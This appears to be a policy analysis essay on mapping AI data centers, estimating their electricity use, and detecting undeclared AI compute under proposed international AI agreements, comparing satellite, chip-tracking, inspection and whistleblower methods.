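Maps of data centers also affect estimates of electricity demand. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) identified 403 large data centers in the United States and estimated that they used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025. The sites include buildings that colocation companies run for hyperscale tenants, and the estimate covers all computing, not just AI.

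The researchers compared this with about 120 terawatt-hours for all American hyperscale data centers, based on figures from the International Energy Agency. They concluded that their sites covered 56 to 82 percent of national hyperscale consumption. The range comes from varying the assumed average load from 48 to 70 percent of capacity. The 403 sites stay the same throughout, so the range doesn't reflect uncertainty about how many sites the researchers missed.

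Gaps in coverage still limit what the figures can show about individual states. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa used 48 of the 82 terawatt-hours in the central estimate, or 59 percent. Guidi and colleagues wrote that these states likely have a similarly dominant share of the national total. That may be right, but another 38 terawatt-hours are missing. The four states' share would be 40 percent if all of that were used in other states, and 72 percent if all of it were used in those four.

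Virginia accounts for 26 percent of the electricity in the dataset. By the same method, its true share could be between 18 and 49 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but a state regulator who treated 26 percent as precise would be assuming that the missing sites are distributed much like the known ones.

A map of hyperscale data centers can't replace a map of AI data centers either. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites in the hyperscale dataset, and Texas has 22. On Epoch AI's map, Texas leads with 14 sites, twice as many as Virginia. The two datasets define a site differently, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

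Compulsory reporting could remove much of the uncertainty about electricity use. If the operators of the 403 data centers had to report their meter readings, researchers wouldn't need to guess the average load. Under rules the European Union adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power have to report figures such as energy consumption and water use to an EU database every year.

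The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough that a well-completed database would be a good inventory of buildings, including the smaller sites that rarely make the news. At the ratios for xAI's Atlanta cluster and Fairwater Atlanta, 500 kilowatts would support 330 to 600 H100e, far below the size that public maps can capture.

A reporting scheme like the EU's would be of limited use for finding AI compute. The EU's rules distinguish colocation from other types of data center, but they don't require a public list of tenants or their AI chips. A colocation operator can measure how much electricity its building uses without knowing what its customers run. The EU also keeps data on individual sites confidential and publishes only aggregates, so researchers can't check a map against the entries.

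Converting the aggregate electricity figures to compute wouldn't work well either. Compute per megawatt differs widely even between AI sites such as New Carlisle and Abilene, and a megawatt of ordinary cloud servers provides no AI compute. So a country with many AI data centers could report the same electricity use as one with almost no AI chips.

Low response rates would distort national shares if most operators reported in one country and few did in another, as in the example of countries A and B. A legal duty to report improves coverage only if someone checks who hasn't complied.

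The US Energy Information Administration's regular survey of utilities doesn't separate data centers from offices and shops, because it groups electricity sales into broad classes such as commercial and industrial. In early 2024, the agency used an emergency procedure to begin a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped that survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected.

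Reports on chips would address the questions about AI more directly. The monthly reports under the new US export rule could help officials estimate how many advanced chips American companies receive in the five countries. Combined with licensing data and the identities of end users, they might eventually be enough to estimate offshore rental. They would still miss chips smuggled elsewhere, and they wouldn't cover ordinary sales within the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

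### Which uses can tolerate the gaps

Growth rates can be accurate even when coverage is low, as long as it stays about the same:

Apparent growth = true growth × change in coverage

The total on Epoch AI's map has grown much faster than the world's deployed compute. Anyone who used that total to measure growth in compute would mostly be measuring how many sites the researchers had added.

Tracking the largest systems works better because they are the hardest to miss. Pilz and colleagues found growth of 2.5 times a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7) among systems that ranked in the world's ten most powerful when they started running. Finding more small clusters wouldn't affect this trend, but finding one as large as the leaders could.

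Trends in national shares are much less reliable. In the same dataset, China's share rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to 15 percent by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real or a result of their low coverage. A government could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about its policies from either the rise or the fall.

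To get a total from a partial list, researchers need a separate estimate of how much is missing. Pilz and colleagues suggested each country's true capacity was probably 5 to 10 times what they had found. For the United States, this gives 4.3 million to 8.5 million H100e. But Epoch AI's later sales estimates imply only about 6.7 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2024. If those estimates are right, the upper part of the US range is impossible. A multiplier that is reasonable for the whole world may not suit each country.

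A site's absence from a map is strong evidence against its existence only if researchers would probably have found it. They would be unlikely to miss a new gigawatt campus in Texas for long. But a Chinese company could rent 760 H100s in a shared building in Johor, enough to reach the US licensing threshold, and the map would look the same.

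## Finding undeclared compute under an international agreement

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone can use to train an AI model. Each country would declare its AI data centers and let others check them. But a country might leave some undeclared, so the agreement would need a way to find them.

Epoch AI improves its public map whenever it adds a site, but a verifier, meaning a government or international body that checks whether others are complying, has to show that no large undeclared cluster exists. It may also face an owner who is trying to hide one, whereas most companies on the map announced their projects or at least applied for permits. But unlike researchers, governments can demand sales records, question employees, send inspectors and use their intelligence agencies.

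A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was likely to find what it was looking for. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a hidden cluster, then searches and finds nothing. It should lower its estimate to about 2 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of finding such a cluster, but only to about 11 percent if the search had a 50 percent chance.

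### What the main proposals would do

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treated unauthorized data centers as a violation in their own right, separate from unauthorized training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, went further and divided verification into four goals. The verifier has to confirm that:

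- declared AI work is what its owner says it is
- that work follows the rules
- declared data centers aren't doing other large-scale work
- no large undeclared clusters exist

A country that wants to cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so verification is only about as reliable as its weakest check. If the verifier had a 95 percent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, it would catch a careful cheater about 30 percent of the time.

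Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of high-end chips running for months. They propose six mostly independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They list satellite images and open sources only as supplements because they consider these sources less robust. The methods behind Epoch AI's map would therefore play a minor role in this scheme.

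*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the search methods in more detail. Satellites could reveal the construction of data centers and power plants, but probably couldn't distinguish AI data centers from others. Analysts could also study power grids, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Human sources include spies, whistleblowers and people who accidentally reveal information.

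Scher and Thiergart think governments could put satellites and human sources to use within a year. But their ratings assume as much political will as the United States had after the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of them.

The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²².

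Countries would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100e and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 50 percent utilization, they would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years.

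The same appendix rates how useful each method would be to an international verifier:

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
| Power monitoring | Very | Very | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
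| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Supply chain tracking | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblower programs | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |

These ratings are the drafters' judgments, not test results. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as 10,000 H100e, which is more than 600 times the size of the smallest cluster that countries would have to declare.

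### Why detection gets harder as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden clusters is the part of an agreement that fails first as the relevant amount of compute shrinks. They compare it with two other tasks: making sure monitored sites follow the rules, and making sure new chips end up at monitored sites. In both, the verifier already knows which chips or factories to watch. If monitoring doesn't work well enough, the verifier can insist that a data center shut down or a factory stop production, but it can't do that with a cluster it hasn't found.

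A site with 10,000 H100e must remove about 10 MW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would look odd on a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

A site with 1,000 H100e could use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning units of a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

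The number of places to check also grows as smaller data centers are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data center above 10 MW, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Visiting every one above 0.1 MW would take much more work, and neither figure includes data centers disguised as something else.

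Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, two of which included no measures for finding hidden sites. The others mostly listed methods without addressing how small a site those methods could detect.

### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW and might fail below that. Their only source for this threshold is a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to their summary, the classifier detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

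The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret without knowing how many sites it covers. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one site in ten would get a perfect score 12 percent of the time. False alarms also matter in a nationwide search, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings.

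Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their engineering argument gives it some independent support, because cooling towers generally make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. But large sites such as Colossus 2 and Amazon's standard buildings don't always have cooling towers.

The limit also makes sense only for clusters that have a building to themselves. The xAI cluster in Atlanta is above the limit, but satellite images of the shared building wouldn't reveal it.

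So 10 MW is a reasonable rough estimate of the size at which a standalone data center becomes easy to recognize. But it isn't good evidence that satellites would find every larger cluster, especially if the owner were hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out.

Even if the limit in megawatts stays the same, more compute will fit below it over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At these ratios, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100e now and 22,900 then. A treaty that limits compute would need better detection every year to keep finding clusters with the same number of H100e.

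### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on the chips because they doubt that searching for buildings would work. One reason is that companies can train a model across several sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could consist of 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each data center would draw about 6 MW, the amount 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart consider that too little to stand out.

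But splitting up a cluster also gives the verifier more chances to find part of it. A verifier with an independent 10 percent chance of finding each of the 20 sites would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one site wouldn't reveal the others, but it would justify a much closer search.

Another reason to track chips is that most data centers have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI computing used more than 80 percent of data center power. Some data centers also run classified government networks, so countries would resist a rule that opened all data centers to foreign inspectors.

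The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a verifier would have to watch fewer than 20 chip factories, although China is developing its own supply chain.

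*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that a verifier doesn't need to search everywhere for chips if it can show that none could have reached an undeclared site without someone noticing. Inspectors would measure each factory's output, compare it with purchases of materials, and visit suspicious locations. Under the MIRI draft, they would track every new chip until it was installed at a declared site. Factories where this wasn't possible would have to stop making AI chips.

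Chip tracking doesn't depend on the size of a building, because a chip in a small server room comes from the same factory as one on a gigawatt campus. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking would still work for small clusters. If tracking succeeded, the verifier would only need to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

That is still hard, because around 37 million H100e are already in operation. New chips will soon outnumber these, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

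Sales records could help a verifier calculate how many chips are missing even if it doesn't know where they are. But an error of 1 percent would amount to 370,000 H100e, enough for 37 clusters of 10,000. The records would have to be accurate to within about 0.03 percent to rule out one such cluster. Discarded chips could easily cause larger errors, which may be why the draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

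### Declarations, inspections and whistleblowers

Declarations would cover most existing chips. A government can legally require companies to report their clusters, then compare the reports with sales records and investigate any differences. This should work well for finding clusters that a company forgot to report or left out to avoid the paperwork.

Checking sales records for undeclared compute works less well when the government itself is cheating. It could search its private companies thoroughly but leave out a secret state project, and other countries would have less access to its records. The MIRI draft suggests that international inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of all of it.

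Inspections can determine whether a particular building contains AI chips. AI Frontiers' *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that human inspectors alone could verify a slowdown, because a refusal to let them in would itself justify action against the site. It bases this approach on nuclear enrichment, where states can pressure a country that turns inspectors away.

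This is a good argument for sites that a verifier already suspects, but it doesn't help choose which of thousands of ordinary buildings to inspect. Also, according to the same argument, enrichment plants are very hard to hide, while a cluster of 1,000 H100e might not be.

Whistleblowers could alert verifiers to undeclared compute. The MIRI draft rates them as very useful to international verifiers for clusters of every size it covers. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because whether whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

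Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87 percent if 100 people know, but only 18 percent if 10 do. Whistleblower programs, too, are therefore less likely to expose small clusters, because these need fewer staff.

### How much compute might escape

A researcher at MIRI expects the agreement to bring the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones under monitoring. The researcher says nobody knows how many would remain unmonitored, but guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents.

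The power these chips would need depends on their generation:

| Hardware | 10,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | Number of 10 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 14.5 MW | 727 MW | 2 to 73 |
| B200s, at Fairwater Atlanta's ratio | 8.3 MW | 414 MW | 1 to 42 |
| Google Omaha's projected ratio for 2028 | 4.4 MW | 218 MW | 1 to 22 |

The low end of the guess is therefore one or two sites of about the size at which satellite detection may start to fail. If the chips are B200s, the high end amounts to a campus larger than Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin. A single hidden campus of that size seems very unlikely, but dozens of smaller sites are more plausible.

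How much the range matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their limit at 10²⁷. Using the draft's assumption of 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic:

Training time = operations / (number of H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

| Hidden compute | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
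|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 34 minutes | 23 days |

Under the stricter limit, even a project at the low end could commit a violation in little more than a day. Under the looser limit, other countries would have about three years to discover a project at the low end, but only about three weeks to discover one at the high end.

These times assume that one organization controls all the hidden chips and can use them together. If 500 unrelated owners each had 1,000 H100e, each would need at least 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations, but could reach 10²⁴ in 12 days. The total number of missing chips is therefore less informative than the largest number that someone could combine.

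The guess seems optimistic compared with Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling into China. If the true figure is near the top of the range, 1.6 million H100e, the verifier would have to find more than two thirds of the smuggled chips to bring the missing total below 500,000, even if no other chips were missing. But a Chinese government that had joined the agreement in good faith could probably find many of them through its own companies.

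The number of hidden chips should fall over time as chips break down and investigators find more of them. But better algorithms could make the remaining chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, two thirds of the hidden chips would have to disappear every year to keep their potential from growing. This is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

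### What today's public coverage implies

The 54 percent of deployed AI compute missing from Epoch AI's map is about 20 million H100e, or 40 times the high end of the MIRI researcher's guess. To match that guess, a verifier would have to account for at least 98.6 percent of today's stock.

The difference is less discouraging than it looks, because most of the compute missing from the map could still be declared under an agreement. Much of it belongs to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which know where their chips are and would have to declare them.

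The map's 46 percent coverage doesn't mean that a verifier could find about half of all secret clusters, because their owners would try to avoid leaving the public leads that Epoch AI relies on. The map's usual minimum size is also ten times the supposed 10 MW detection limit, so its coverage can't show whether that limit is right.

Ownership data can't set a reliable upper limit on hidden compute either. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips, because researchers can probably attribute the rest to known companies. But those attributions are mostly estimates, and a known owner can hide chips too. A company known to have bought 100,000 chips may not keep all of them at its declared sites.

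Public maps would be more useful for checking declarations. If a country left a mapped campus off its list, other countries could point to the images and permits and ask for an explanation without revealing any secret intelligence. A map made before an agreement would also be harder to dismiss as an accusation invented during a dispute.

Governments would need to test searches to learn how well they find hidden sites. Scher and colleagues recommend funding pilot projects that use satellite data and open sources. In a useful pilot, the organizers would know the locations of AI clusters of different sizes, including some in shared buildings, and the searchers would not. The organizers could then measure how many clusters the searchers found and how many ordinary buildings they flagged by mistake.
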